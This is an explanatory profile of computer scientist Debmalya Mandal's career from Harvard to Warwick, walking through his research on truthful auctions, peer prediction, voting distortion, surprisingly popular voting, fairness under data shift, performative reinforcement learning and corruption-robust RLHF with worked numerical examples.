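# Debmalya Mandal: career and research from Harvard to Warwick

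## Who is Debmalya Mandal, and how did he get to Warwick?

Debmalya Mandal is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Warwick in England, where he belongs to the research group on the foundations of AI and machine learning. Most of his work is theoretical. He typically builds a mathematical model of a situation in which people or programs give information to a system, then proves how well a method can perform in that situation.

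Mandal lists three current research directions on his Warwick page. On fairness, he asks how to ensure that the decisions of AI systems meet desirable guarantees. On reinforcement learning, he asks how to design algorithms for settings with several objectives, or where the system changes the world it acts in. On alignment, he asks how to align or incentivise large AI systems to achieve desirable outcomes. His personal home page instead lists social choice theory, information elicitation (getting people to report what they know), algorithmic fairness, reinforcement learning and causality. The absence of alignment from that list fits the order of topics in his papers, where auctions came first, then honest reporting and voting, and learning from human feedback came later.

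### Auctions and crowdsourcing, 2014 and 2015

The earliest entries in Mandal's *Publications* are five papers with Yadati Narahari, a computer scientist who works on game theory. All five are about incentives, and most belong to mechanism design, which is the design of rules that lead to a good outcome even when people pursue their own interests. For example, if one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece first, the cutter has a reason to make the halves equal.

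A cutter who knows that his sister cares only about the icing can exploit cut-and-choose by cutting a small iced piece and a large plain one, which she will leave for him. Mechanism designers often want a rule to be strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Suppose a neighbour sells a used bicycle by sealed bids, gives it to the highest bidder and charges the second-highest bid. The bicycle is worth £80 to Anna. If the best rival bid is £60, she pays £60 whether she bids £70, £80 or £200, and if she bids less than £60 she misses the chance to buy the bicycle for less than it is worth to her. If the best rival bid is £95, she can win only by paying £95, which is more than it is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does, so she can do no better than bid £80. If the neighbour charged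 winners their own bid, Anna would have a reason to bid less than £80.

Two of the five papers have "truthful" in their titles, which is the auction literature's term for this kind of property. One is the 2014 paper, which Mandal and Narahari wrote alone, on the auctions in which search engines sell several advertising places on a single results page. The other, with Arpita Biswas and Shweta Jain, is about hiring crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) for urgent jobs on a fixed budget, while still learning about the workers. Mandal and Narahari wrote a third paper with Praphul Chandra and Prasenjit Dey, on crowd workers who are both unreliable and strategic, and a fourth with Arupratan Ray, on how a buyer should run an auction among sellers who can each supply a limited amount. The fifth, with Rohith Vallam and Priyanka Bhatt, is about how to get students to take part in online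 course discussion forums.

It is unclear from Mandal's pages what post he held at the time. Both of his profiles begin with Harvard, and his publication list doesn't include affiliations. Four of the five papers came out in 2015, after he had started at Harvard, but his Harvard adviser did not co-author any of them, so they probably report work from before the move.

### Harvard, 2014 to 2019

That adviser was David Parkes, a computer scientist who works on mechanism design and multi-agent systems and who has been dean of Harvard's engineering school since October 2023. Parkes (2026) lists Mandal in his curriculum vitae as his doctoral student from September 2014 to June 2019. Mandal's dissertation is titled *Decision Making with Heterogeneous Agents: Elicitation, Aggregation, and Causal Effects*. "Heterogeneous agents" are people who differ from one another, and the rest of the title roughly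 describes his research in those years.

Elicitation meant peer prediction, a way of paying people for reports that nobody can check. Each payment depends on how a person's report compares with other people's. Mandal joined a group that had already done extensive work on the subject. Jens Witkowski, whom Parkes co-advised, had finished a dissertation on it in June 2014, and Victor Shnayder finished another in May 2016. Parkes also held a Google award for "Incentive-aligned Information Elicitation" from 2015 to 2017. Mandal's first paper on peer prediction was a 2016 workshop paper with Shnayder, Matthew Leifer, Galen Pickard and Parkes. He wrote the next one, in 2017, with Parkes, Arpit Agarwal and Nisarg Shah.

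Mandal's work on aggregation was about voting, which brought him into social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose seven friends are choosing a restaurant. Three rank curry first and noodles second. Two rank noodles first, two rank pizza first, and all four of these rank curry last. If the option with the most first choices wins, the group eats curry. But in head-to-head votes, noodles beat curry by four to three and pizza by five to two. The same preferences can produce different winners under different rules, and social choice theorists study what each rule can guarantee.

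They may want a rule to guarantee, for example, high social welfare, which is the average (or sum) of everyone's utility from a decision. Suppose three flatmates vote on whether to get a cat. On a scale from 0 to 10, two of them rate life with a cat at 6 and life without one at 5. The third is allergic and rates life with a cat at 0 and life without one at 9. The cat wins by two votes to one, although the flat's total utility is 12 with it and 19 without it. The ballots record which option each flatmate prefers, but not how strongly. Shah and David Woodruff became Mandal's main co-authors on this problem. They wrote a paper with him and Ariel Procaccia in 2019 and another with him in 2020, both about how much voters have to communicate for the outcome to be close to the best one.

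Mandal has less visible work on the causal topic in the dissertation title. Mandal and Parkes had a 2018 workshop paper on estimating causal effects from data collected over time, and Mandal's home page still lists causality as an interest.

Goran Radanovic, who would later be Mandal's mentor in Germany, wrote a workshop paper on fairness with him in 2017, along with Parkes, Yang Liu and Christos Dimitrakakis. Radanovic, Mandal and Parkes then studied peer prediction in long-term forecasting, in a paper that came out in 2020.

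### Columbia, 2019 to 2021

According to Parkes, Mandal's first job after his doctorate was a postdoctoral fellowship at Columbia University's Data Science Institute. His mentor there was Daniel Hsu, a computer scientist who works on machine learning and the statistics behind it. Hsu lists Mandal among his postdoctoral scholars for 2019 to 2021.

Columbia's Data Science Institute, in *Postdoctoral Fellows*, described Mandal's research as designing large-scale voting systems and verifying and ensuring the fairness of AI systems. He had already worked on voting at Harvard, but fairness was a new subject that he took up with new colleagues. In 2020, he wrote a paper with Hsu, Hsu's student Samuel Deng, Suman Jana and Jeannette Wing on keeping a classifier fair when it is used on data unlike its training data. He worked with Deng and Hsu again in 2022, along with Yilin Guo, on a paper about meta-learning,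 where a system uses experience with many related tasks to learn a new one from few examples.

Mandal's co-authors on voting changed more slowly, and Shah remained one of them. Hadi Hosseini and Kevin Shi, a doctoral student of Hsu's, joined for a 2021 paper on recovering a correct ranking from a crowd's votes. Hosseini has continued that work with Mandal and Amrit Puhan in papers from 2024 and 2025. Agarwal, the co-author from 2017, also became a fellow at the institute. In 2020, Mandal began a separate collaboration with Long Tran-Thanh, Nick Bishop and Hau Chan on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. He and Tran-Thanh returned to bandits in 2024.

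### The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, by February 2023

Mandal's next post was at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), a German research institute. Hsu's home page, *Daniel Hsu*, lists his moves from Columbia to MPI-SWS and then to Warwick, but without years. Hsu's dates for the Columbia post end in 2021. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives MPI-SWS as Mandal's address in its version of 8 February 2023, so he arrived there between 2021 and that date.

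Mandal names Radanovic as his mentor there and Social and Information Systems as his department. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists him under K. Gummadi's group.

Mandal changed subject after the move. Nearly everything he has written with Radanovic since then is about reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning a policy that earns high reward over a sequence of actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For an app that picks videos, the situation is what the viewer has watched so far, the action is the next video, and the reward might be 1 if the viewer watches to the end. Because actions have later consequences, the goal is a high total reward over time. Mandal and colleagues calculate this total in the standard way, multiplying a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1.

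A lurid video that earns a reward of 1 and then drives the viewer away is worth 1 in total. If γ is 0.9, an endless run of decent videos that earn 0.5 each is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so a good policy chooses the decent videos even though the lurid one earns more at first.

Standard RL methods treat users' habits as fixed. Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Radanovic dropped that assumption because a recommender system changes who uses it and how they behave, just as self-driving cars may change how pedestrians cross the road. They call a setting performative when deploying a policy changes the environment that was assumed to be fixed during training.

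Triantafyllou also worked with Mandal, Radanovic and Aleksa Sukovic on tracing how one agent's action affects the outcome through the behaviour of other agents. Adish Singla, another MPI-SWS researcher, has co-written papers with Mandal on attacks and bad data. One, written with Mohammad Mohammadi and Jonathan Nöther in 2023, is about an attacker who spoils a learner's training by controlling another agent in the same environment. Andi Nika led a 2024 paper on learning to play two-player games from partly corrupted records. Jiarui Gan and Rupak Majumdar worked with Mandal and Radanovic on a problem closer to Mandal's early work in mechanism design, in which one party tries to steer another over many steps while the two can exchange messages.

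### Warwick

Dated documents place Mandal's move to Warwick between February 2023, when he still gave MPI-SWS as his address, and July 2026. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) gives his address as Warwick in a version dated 1 July 2026. An address on a revised preprint can be newer than the work itself, so that version shows only that he had moved by then.

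Mandal continued to work with Max Planck researchers after his post there ended. Three of his four co-authors on the same paper, Nika, Singla and Radanovic, are at MPI-SWS, and the fourth, Parameswaran Kamalaruban, is an independent researcher in London. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use when nobody can write the reward down. For example, no formula measures how helpful a chat assistant's reply is, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons from people called labelers, estimate a reward function that would explain the labelers' choices, and train the system by reinforcement learning to score well on it.

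The estimate requires an assumption about how choices relate to rewards, and Mandal and colleagues use a common one. If the second output's reward is higher than the first's by d, the labeler prefers the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). With d = 0 the labeler is equally likely to choose either output, with d = 1 the labeler chooses the better one about 73% of the time, and with d = 3 about 95%. The learner sees only the choices and must infer the rewards from them. False comparisons, whether from an attacker or a careless labeler, can therefore distort the estimated reward and then the policy, and the paper is about finding a good policy despite them.

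Mandal's publication list is too incomplete to be a good guide to this latest period. Its newest entries are from 2025. It omits the human-feedback paper and *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, although it includes three later papers on performative reinforcement learning. It also omits a 2024 paper on performative environments that shift gradually, which Mandal wrote with Ben Rank, Triantafyllou and Radanovic. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites that paper.

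## How did he study honest reporting and group decisions?

Most of Mandal's Harvard papers are on elicitation and aggregation, the first two subjects in his dissertation's title. *Publications* lists only one paper on the third, causal effects. *Weighted Tensor Completion for Time-Series Causal Inference* is a 2018 workshop paper he wrote with Parkes. Tensor completion means filling gaps in a table of data with more than two dimensions.

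### Peer prediction

Suppose an app pays people to report whether restaurants are noisy, and its owner cannot visit the restaurants to check. The simplest form of peer prediction, output agreement, pays two people whenever their reports match. But two people who always say "yes" will match every time without visiting anywhere. Output agreement also discourages people from reporting unusual knowledge. In an example from Lehmann (2024), *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, two players in a game label the same photograph. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

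In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way, for questions with two possible answers, to stop people from profiting by lazily answering "yes". Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues describe how it works in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). Each person answers several questions. Two people earn 1 if they agree on a question they share, and lose 1 if the first person's answer to another question matches the second person's answer to a third. Nobody knows in advance which questions will be used to reward agreement. Answers to different questions match by chance, so subtracting those matches leaves a payment for agreement beyond chance.

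Suppose half of all restaurants are noisy, and two honest visitors each judge correctly 80% of the time. They agree about the same restaurant with probability 0.68, because both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Their reports on different restaurants match with probability 0.5, so each visitor earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. Two people who always say "yes" each earn 1 − 1 = 0. Under output agreement, they would each have earned 1, and the honest visitors only 0.68 on average.

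This rule is not strategyproof. If one visitor reports the opposite of what she heard, the other does better by reversing his reports too. The rule guarantees only that visitors cannot earn more on average through any joint plan than they would if everyone reported honestly.

Exact matching works less well when there are more than two answers. For example, two careful markers may often give the same essay a 4 and a 5. The exact-match rule is safe if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely from the peer. Victor Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform did not meet that condition. Shnayder, Arpit Agarwal, Rafael Frongillo and David Parkes devised the Correlated Agreement mechanism for such cases. It pays for answers that tend to occur together, whether or not they are the same.

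For every pair of answers i and j, the mechanism uses the quantity

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j).

P(i, j) is the probability that the first person sees i and the second sees j on the same task. P(i)P(j) is the probability of that pair on two different tasks. If Δ(i, j) is positive, the pair counts as a match. As before, people earn 1 for a match on a shared task and lose 1 for a match across different tasks. In the restaurant example, Δ is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for two "yes" answers or two "no" answers, and −0.09 for the mixed pairs. An honest visitor's average payment is the sum of the positive entries, which is again 0.18.

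Shnayder and colleagues call the resulting guarantee informed truthfulness. It means that no strategy, even a coordinated one, pays more on average than everyone reporting honestly, and that answering without looking at the task pays strictly less. If the designer doesn't know the table of Δ values, the mechanism can estimate it from the reports, and the guarantee then holds approximately.

Mandal's first contribution was to allow for questions that differ from one another. For example, two people asked whether a café has a toilet can both guess "yes" without visiting, and their answers will match. If the penalty is based on other questions whose answers split evenly, it cancels only half of their reward. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, extended Correlated Agreement to this setting, motivated by reports about places in a city. In simulations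 using reports from a crowdsourcing platform, their version gave much better incentives than other mechanisms.

### Users who differ

People also differ in how often they are right. Suppose the honest visitor's peer is wrong 80% of the time. The two agree about the same restaurant with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, but their reports on different restaurants still match with probability 0.5. Under the two-answer rule, the honest visitor now earns −0.18 on average. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) points out that Dasgupta and Ghosh avoided this case by assuming that any two people's answers are positively correlated.

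Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) write in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, the journal version of a 2017 conference paper, that this assumption is usually reasonable when there are two possible answers. With more answers, ordinary differences in style can cause problems. They imagine a course in which some students grade essays accurately, some use only A and E, and some give good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones. An A from a student who uses only A and E should count as a match with a B from an accurate student, and with an E from a student who reverses good and bad grades.

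One solution is a separate table of Δ values for every pair of users. In the table for the honest visitor and her unreliable peer, opposite answers would count as matches, and she would earn 0.18 again. But 100 users form 4,950 pairs, and most pairs will have too few tasks in common to estimate a table. Agarwal and colleagues instead group users with similar reporting habits into clusters and learn one table for each pair of clusters and one for each cluster with itself, so ten clusters need 55 tables.

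Their clustering algorithm assigns users to clusters one at a time. To decide whether Ben belongs with Alice, it picks a third user, Chloe, who has done enough of the same tasks as each of them. It compares the table for Ben and Chloe with the table for Alice and Chloe. If the two tables are close, Ben joins Alice's cluster. If he fits no existing cluster, he starts a new one.

Clustering makes the guarantee approximate. Let ε₁ be the largest gap between the true table for two users and the table for their clusters, and let ε₂ be the largest error in estimating the clusters' tables. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, even by coordinating, users can't earn more than ε₁ + ε₂ above what they would earn on a bonus task if everyone were honest. The proof works because the mechanism uses only the sign of each Δ value. An estimate can have the wrong sign only if its error is at least as large as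 the true value, so small errors can flip the signs only of weak correlations, which contribute little to the payment.

Users earn strictly less by being lazy than by being honest if every user's honest earnings, calculated with exact tables, exceed ε₁ + ε₂. In the restaurant example, the two errors would have to total less than 0.18. More data can shrink ε₂, but ε₁ depends on how similar the users in each cluster are. The result also assumes that users can't work out who their peers are likely to be. If they could, users of the same type might coordinate on a strategy that earns more than honesty.

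Agarwal and colleagues tested the clustering on eight crowdsourcing datasets, each with 10 to 766 workers. The tasks included judging the mood of tweets, identifying dogs and deciding whether a waterbird was a duck. When there were 15% as many clusters as workers, the most an average worker could gain by misreporting was less than 20% of expected pay and less than 5% of the maximum.

A possible gain of up to a fifth of expected pay is not negligible. The test covered only the clustering error, because the workers had too few tasks in common to measure the learning error. The researchers also worked out each worker's habits from the known correct answers, which someone who needs peer prediction would often not have.

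### The forecasting experiment

Those figures are calculations from old reports, so they can't show how people respond to the payments. In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (2020), Mandal, Radanović and Parkes tried peer prediction on 891 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For seven days in October 2018, the workers forecast 18 events in sport, politics and economics, and entertainment. One question was whether Bitcoin's price would go above $6,500 on the last day.

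Forecasts can eventually be checked, so they are usually rewarded with a scoring rule. Under the rule in this experiment, a forecast of probability f scores 1 − (1 − f)² if the event happens and 1 − f² if it doesn't, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.96 or 0.36. People who think an event is 80% likely maximise their expected score by saying 0.8. But they learn their score only once the outcome is known, and may lose interest before then. Peer prediction can give them feedback every day, because it needs only other people's forecasts.

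Mandal and colleagues compared four schemes:

| Scheme | Workers | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 207 | Paid at the end, with daily reminders |
| Peer prediction | 220 | Paid daily by Correlated Agreement |
| Both payments | 226 | Half the expected pay from each method |
| Scoring rule with rank | 238 | Paid at the end, and told daily which quarter of the group their peer-prediction score fell in |

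They set the bonuses so that every scheme had the same expected pay, 4 cents per question per day. To apply Correlated Agreement to probabilities, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and estimated the table from an earlier forecasting project. They also averaged each score over 100 peers to make it less random.

Both groups that received daily peer-prediction payments updated their forecasts more, returned to the site more often and changed their forecasts by more than the scoring-rule group. The rank group returned significantly less often than the scoring-rule group. Mandal and colleagues then looked only at the 75 users who had updated most by the final day. Among these, the rank group updated more and made larger changes than the scoring-rule group, but did not differ significantly in how often they returned. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it selects people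 partly by the behaviour the experiment was meant to measure.

The scoring-rule and rank groups generally made the most accurate forecasts, though they were not the most active. Mandal and colleagues argue that adding rank feedback should beat the scoring rule alone over longer periods, because it increases engagement. This is a conjecture, since their experiment lasted only a week and its evidence on engagement in the rank group is mixed.

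Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, including peer prediction, for eliciting reports that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. He mainly blames their complexity, since incentives don't work on people who can't see how their reports affect their pay. Mandal and colleagues tried to address this problem with a tutorial that let workers adjust a forecast and see the bonus change, without showing them a formula.

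### Correlated voting

Voters can also have reasons to be dishonest. Suppose three friends rank four restaurants, and a first place earns 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last place 0. Two of them rank curry first and noodles second. The third friend ranks noodles first and curry second, so curry wins by 8 points to 7. But if the third friend puts curry last, curry gets 6 points and noodles win. Methods that give points for each position are also called scoring rules, but they are unrelated to the scoring rules for forecasts.

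In *Correlated Voting* (2016), Mandal and Parkes studied how often voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. According to the abstract, if voters' preferences are positively correlated, the probability that anyone could gain this way falls exponentially with the number of voters, for any scoring rule. The best earlier result, which was for independent preferences, gave a rate of 1/√n for n voters. At that rate, a hundred times as many voters makes manipulation only ten times less likely. With an exponential rate, if adding a certain number of voters halves the probability, adding the same number again halves it again.

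Intuitively, one voter can change the result only when the leading options are nearly tied. If voters tend to agree, the leader's margin grows roughly in proportion to the number of voters, and near ties soon become very rare. Mandal and Parkes measured agreement by Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. They also showed that the exponential rate holds in two specific models of correlated rankings they adapted from machine learning.

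The result means that problems like the three friends' are rare in a large group whose members have similar tastes. They can still occur, so the result doesn't make any scoring rule strategyproof. It also doesn't show that they are rare in an electorate split into two equal camps.

### How much must voters say?

Even honest ballots can produce a poor decision. In the flatmates' vote on a cat, the best option lost although its total utility was 19/12, or about 1.6, times the winner's. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest value this ratio can take, over all the utilities that voters might have. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks the best option. If the rule uses chance to pick the winner, the ratio uses the winner's average total utility.

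Ballots that contain only rankings can lead to very high distortion. With m options, the best possible distortion is of order m² for rules that don't use chance and √m for rules that do, according to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022). For 1,000 options, that is about a million and about 32, ignoring constant factors. Recording a ranking of 1,000 options also takes about 8,500 bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question.

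Mandal, Procaccia, Shah and Woodruff asked in 2019 whether voters could do better with shorter messages if the designer could choose the question. As *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) explains, they assumed only that utilities are non-negative and normalised, for example so that each voter's add up to 1. Many other papers on distortion assume that voters and candidates have positions in a space and that voters prefer nearby candidates. Dropping that assumption makes the results apply more widely but gives the designer less information to use.

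The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) sets out the results. The 2019 paper gives a voting rule that achieves distortion d using on the order of m log(d log m)/d bits per voter. It also proves that any such rule needs at least on the order of m/d² bits per voter if the questions are fixed, and m/d³ if they may be chosen at random. This left a gap between the number of bits the rule used and the proven minimum.

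Mandal, Shah and Woodruff closed the gap in 2020, apart from logarithmic factors. With m options and a target distortion of d, the number of bits needed is of order m/d with fixed questions and m/d³ with random ones. For 1,000 options and a distortion of 10, that gives 100 bits and 1 bit, although the real numbers would be higher with the constants and logarithms included. Both figures fall by a factor of k if the goal is to choose a set of k winners.

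For a distortion of about 32, the best that rankings allow, the fixed-question formula gives about 31 bits. Even if the missing factors made that ten times larger, it would be far below the 8,500 bits in a ranking. So a full ranking can burden voters and still be a poor source of information about welfare. These are worst-case results, however, and a rule with high distortion may do well on typical preferences.

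According to the survey, the two papers gave an almost complete picture of this trade-off for choosing one or several winners. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026), a paper on voting with little communication when preferences depend on distance, cites both papers.

### Surprisingly popular voting

When a vote is on a question with a right answer, the majority can be wrong. Suppose 60% of a crowd think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say Canberra. Many people who know it is Canberra also know that the mistake is common. Say they predict that 70% of the crowd will choose Sydney, while those who choose Sydney predict 90%. The average prediction is then 82% for Sydney and 18% for Canberra. Canberra's actual share of 40% is higher than predicted, so it is the "surprisingly popular" answer. In tests on subjects from geography to art prices, choosing this answer outperformed majority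 voting and voting weighted by confidence.

The method is hard to extend to rankings because there are so many of them. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so voters can't predict the share of votes each ranking would get. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), which Mandal wrote with Hosseini, Shah and Shi, breaks the problem into pairs of options. Four options make only six pairs, and ten make 45.

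For each pair, the algorithm multiplies an option's share of the vote by a factor that depends on the predictions. The factor is larger when the option's supporters expect more opposition than the other side expects. In the Sydney example, Canberra's supporters expect 70% of people to disagree with them, while Sydney's supporters expect only 10%. That difference outweighs Sydney's lead in votes.

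The algorithm also avoids asking for percentages. Each voter predicts which of two options most people will prefer, and the algorithm replaces that prediction with a fixed probability, above one half for one answer and below one half for the other. This helps with an objection from Shnayder and colleagues to methods that ask people for predictions, which is that such questions are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities. But the algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a voter who expects a narrow majority from one who expects a landslide.

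The method depends on informed voters knowing they are in the minority. If the people who chose Canberra had predicted that only 10% would choose Sydney, both sides would have expected equal opposition, and Sydney would have won. The algorithm also includes no payments, so unlike Correlated Agreement, it gives voters no reason to make an effort or be honest.

Mandal's 2024 paper with Hosseini and Puhan is about partial preferences, where voters report on only some of the options. That matters for long lists, since even 30 options make 435 pairs. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024), which they presented at a conference in 2025, is about a model in which everyone's rankings scatter around the same central order, but some groups' rankings scatter more widely than others'. Experts' rankings, for example, would stay close to the centre. *SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset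 of rankings with additional information from voters, cites all three papers.

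## What did the postdoctoral years add?

As a postdoc, Mandal turned from the problem of getting good information to the problem that the world may differ from the data a system learned from, even when that data is good. He studied this first for fairness and then for reinforcement learning.

### Fairness beyond the training data

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to accept or reject. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020) used two measures of fairness between groups. Demographic parity compares acceptance rates, so if a bank's classifier accepts 50% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 0.1. Equalized odds compares acceptance rates among people with the same true outcome, averaging the gap among applicants who would repay and the gap among those who would default.

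Suppose the classifier accepts five of ten men and five of ten women, so the demographic parity gap is 0. The next year, men like the five it accepted become 20% more common and men like the five it rejected become 20% less common, while the opposite happens among women. The same classifier now accepts 60% of men and 40% of women.

Mandal and colleagues found a similar effect in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. An existing method produced a classifier with a gap of at most 0.02 between black and white defendants. When they gave some defendants more weight and others less, the gap rose to at least 0.2. Each feature's distribution looked almost the same as before, so someone checking the features one at a time could easily miss the change.

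Their solution trains the classifier against an adversary, a part of the algorithm that searches for the weighting with the largest gap. The algorithm adds a penalty for that gap and retrains the classifier. The penalty counts against accepting people from the favoured group and in favour of accepting people from the other. The adversary then repeats its search on the new classifier, and the penalties accumulate over the rounds. An outer loop does something similar for accuracy, by giving more weight to the examples that the classifier gets wrong. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from the different rounds.

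The adversary's search is hard because calculating a group's acceptance rate involves dividing by the group's total weight. But if the algorithm fixes each group's total, the search becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The algorithm therefore tries a grid of possible totals and keeps the worst result.

With n training examples, running on the order of n/ε² rounds guarantees a gap of at most 2ε under every possible weighting. This requirement is very strict, because a weighting could put all its weight on one accepted man and one rejected woman, which would make the gap 1. A classifier can meet it only by accepting everyone with nearly the same probability, so it would be of little use to a bank.

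The experiments were more realistic. Mandal and colleagues measured fairness under reweightings that changed no example's weight by more than a set fraction, as in the loan example. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,020 | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Men and women |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Whether a community has a high rate of violent crime | Majority white or not |
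| Law School | 1,823 | Whether a student passes the bar exam | White or not |
| COMPAS | 2,000 | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Black and white |

They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression and three fairness methods, which adjust the data, the training or the finished classifier's decisions. As the reweighting grew stronger, their classifier's gap grew more slowly than the others' on most datasets. But their method reduced accuracy on the original data by up to 5–10%. Without reweighting, their classifier was about as fair as the others, except on COMPAS, where the difference was as much as 12%.

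These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because the inner contest ran for only 5 or 10 rounds. That is far fewer than n/ε², which is 130,000 for about 1,300 training examples and ε = 0.1. But the results suggest that even a short contest helps against moderate changes in the data.

### When the policy changes the world

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and colleagues study changes that the policy causes, whereas in the fairness paper the data might change for any reason. A video app's policy can change the rewards, for example if viewers tire of what they see most. It can also change the transitions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. The idea extends performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classifiers that change the data they are meant to predict.

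Let V(π; π′) be the total reward that policy π earns in the environment that policy π′ creates. A policy π is performatively stable if V(π; π) is at least V(π′; π) for every other policy π′, so once the environment has reacted to π, the developer has no reason to replace π.

The natural way to look for such a policy is to deploy one, observe how the environment reacts, find the best policy for the new environment, and repeat. Suppose an app shows only cookery and football videos, and each round of retraining changes the cookery share from x to 0.5x + 0.2. Starting from 0, the share goes to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 and settles at 0.4, because each round halves its distance from 0.4. If the rule were 1.5x − 0.2, a share of 0.4 would still stay the same, but a share starting at 0.5 would go to 0.55 and then 0.625, moving further from 0.4 each round.

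Retraining may also go round in circles. If viewers quickly tire of whatever they see most, an app that always picks the more rewarding kind of video could show only cookery, then only football, then only cookery again. Mandal and colleagues prevent such jumps with a regulariser, a penalty that they subtract from the reward:

(λ/2) × the sum of d(s, a)² over all situations s and actions a.

Here d(s, a) measures how often the policy takes action a in situation s, counting later steps less. The penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its choices, and λ sets its strength. Suppose the app cares only about the next video, and cookery earns g more than football. Maximising the reward minus the penalty then gives a cookery share of

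x = 1/2 + g/(2λ),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. A larger λ makes the share respond less to g. If viewers come to like what they see, so that g = x − 0.6, then λ = 1 gives exactly the rule 0.5x + 0.2.

The general proof needs the environment to respond gradually. If two policies differ by a small amount in d, the rewards may differ by at most ε_r times that amount and the transitions by at most ε_p times it. With S situations, retraining converges to a stable policy for the regularised objective whenever

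λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

The proof is harder than for prediction because a change in the transitions also changes which values of d are possible. Mandal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by analysing the dual problem, an equivalent form of the optimisation whose constraints stay fixed. They proved similar results for a learner that improves its policy by only a small step each round and for one that sees only samples from the new environment. The sampling result also requires the deployed policy to visit the situations relevant to the new best policy, since otherwise the data would contain nothing about them.

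The bound on λ can be very large. With ten situations, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that don't change, λ must exceed about 76,000. In the video example, a λ that large would keep the cookery share within 0.00001 of one half for any g up to 1, so viewers' tastes would have almost no effect on what the app shows.

Much less regularisation was enough in the simulations. A learner and several other agents steered a figure across a grid towards a goal, avoiding squares that carried a penalty. The learner chose the direction, and the others could overrule it by majority for a small penalty. With λ = 1, retraining converged unless the others responded very abruptly to changes in the learner's policy. With a fixed, milder response, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. When the learner had only samples to train on, more samples brought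 it closer to the stable policy. The other agents followed a smooth formula by design, so the simulations can't show whether real users respond smoothly enough.

Another obstacle is the number of situations, since a real app's viewers can have a vast number of different histories. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) describe each situation and action by a limited number of features and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. Their guarantees depend on the features, not on the number of situations. In the original setting, their method also reduces the required λ by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³, or roughly 30,000 in the ten-situation example. They still assume a gradual response. Mandal also co-wrote papers that extend the framework to environments that react slowly, corrupted data and several learners at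 once.

### Stable but not best

The main objection to this approach is that a stable policy may not be the best one. A performatively optimal policy maximises V(π; π), the reward it earns after the environment has reacted to it. Mandal and colleagues raised the problem themselves, using an example with one situation and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ.

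Always choosing b is stable and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. With ε = 0.2, choosing a 25% of the time raises b's reward to 0.55 and lowers a's to 0.45, for an average of 0.525. Retraining would abandon this better policy because b now looks better than a, even though b's reward is higher only because the policy sometimes chooses a. Mandal and colleagues proved that the loss from settling for their stable policy shrinks towards zero as the environment becomes less sensitive, so the objection matters most when policies have large effects.

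Ziyi Chen and Heng Huang (2025), of the University of Maryland, gave the first method that provably finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Polynomial time means that the computation doesn't grow exponentially as the required accuracy increases. They change the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and measure the reward each version gets in the environment it creates. After testing many such pairs, they move the policy in the direction that seems to raise the reward.

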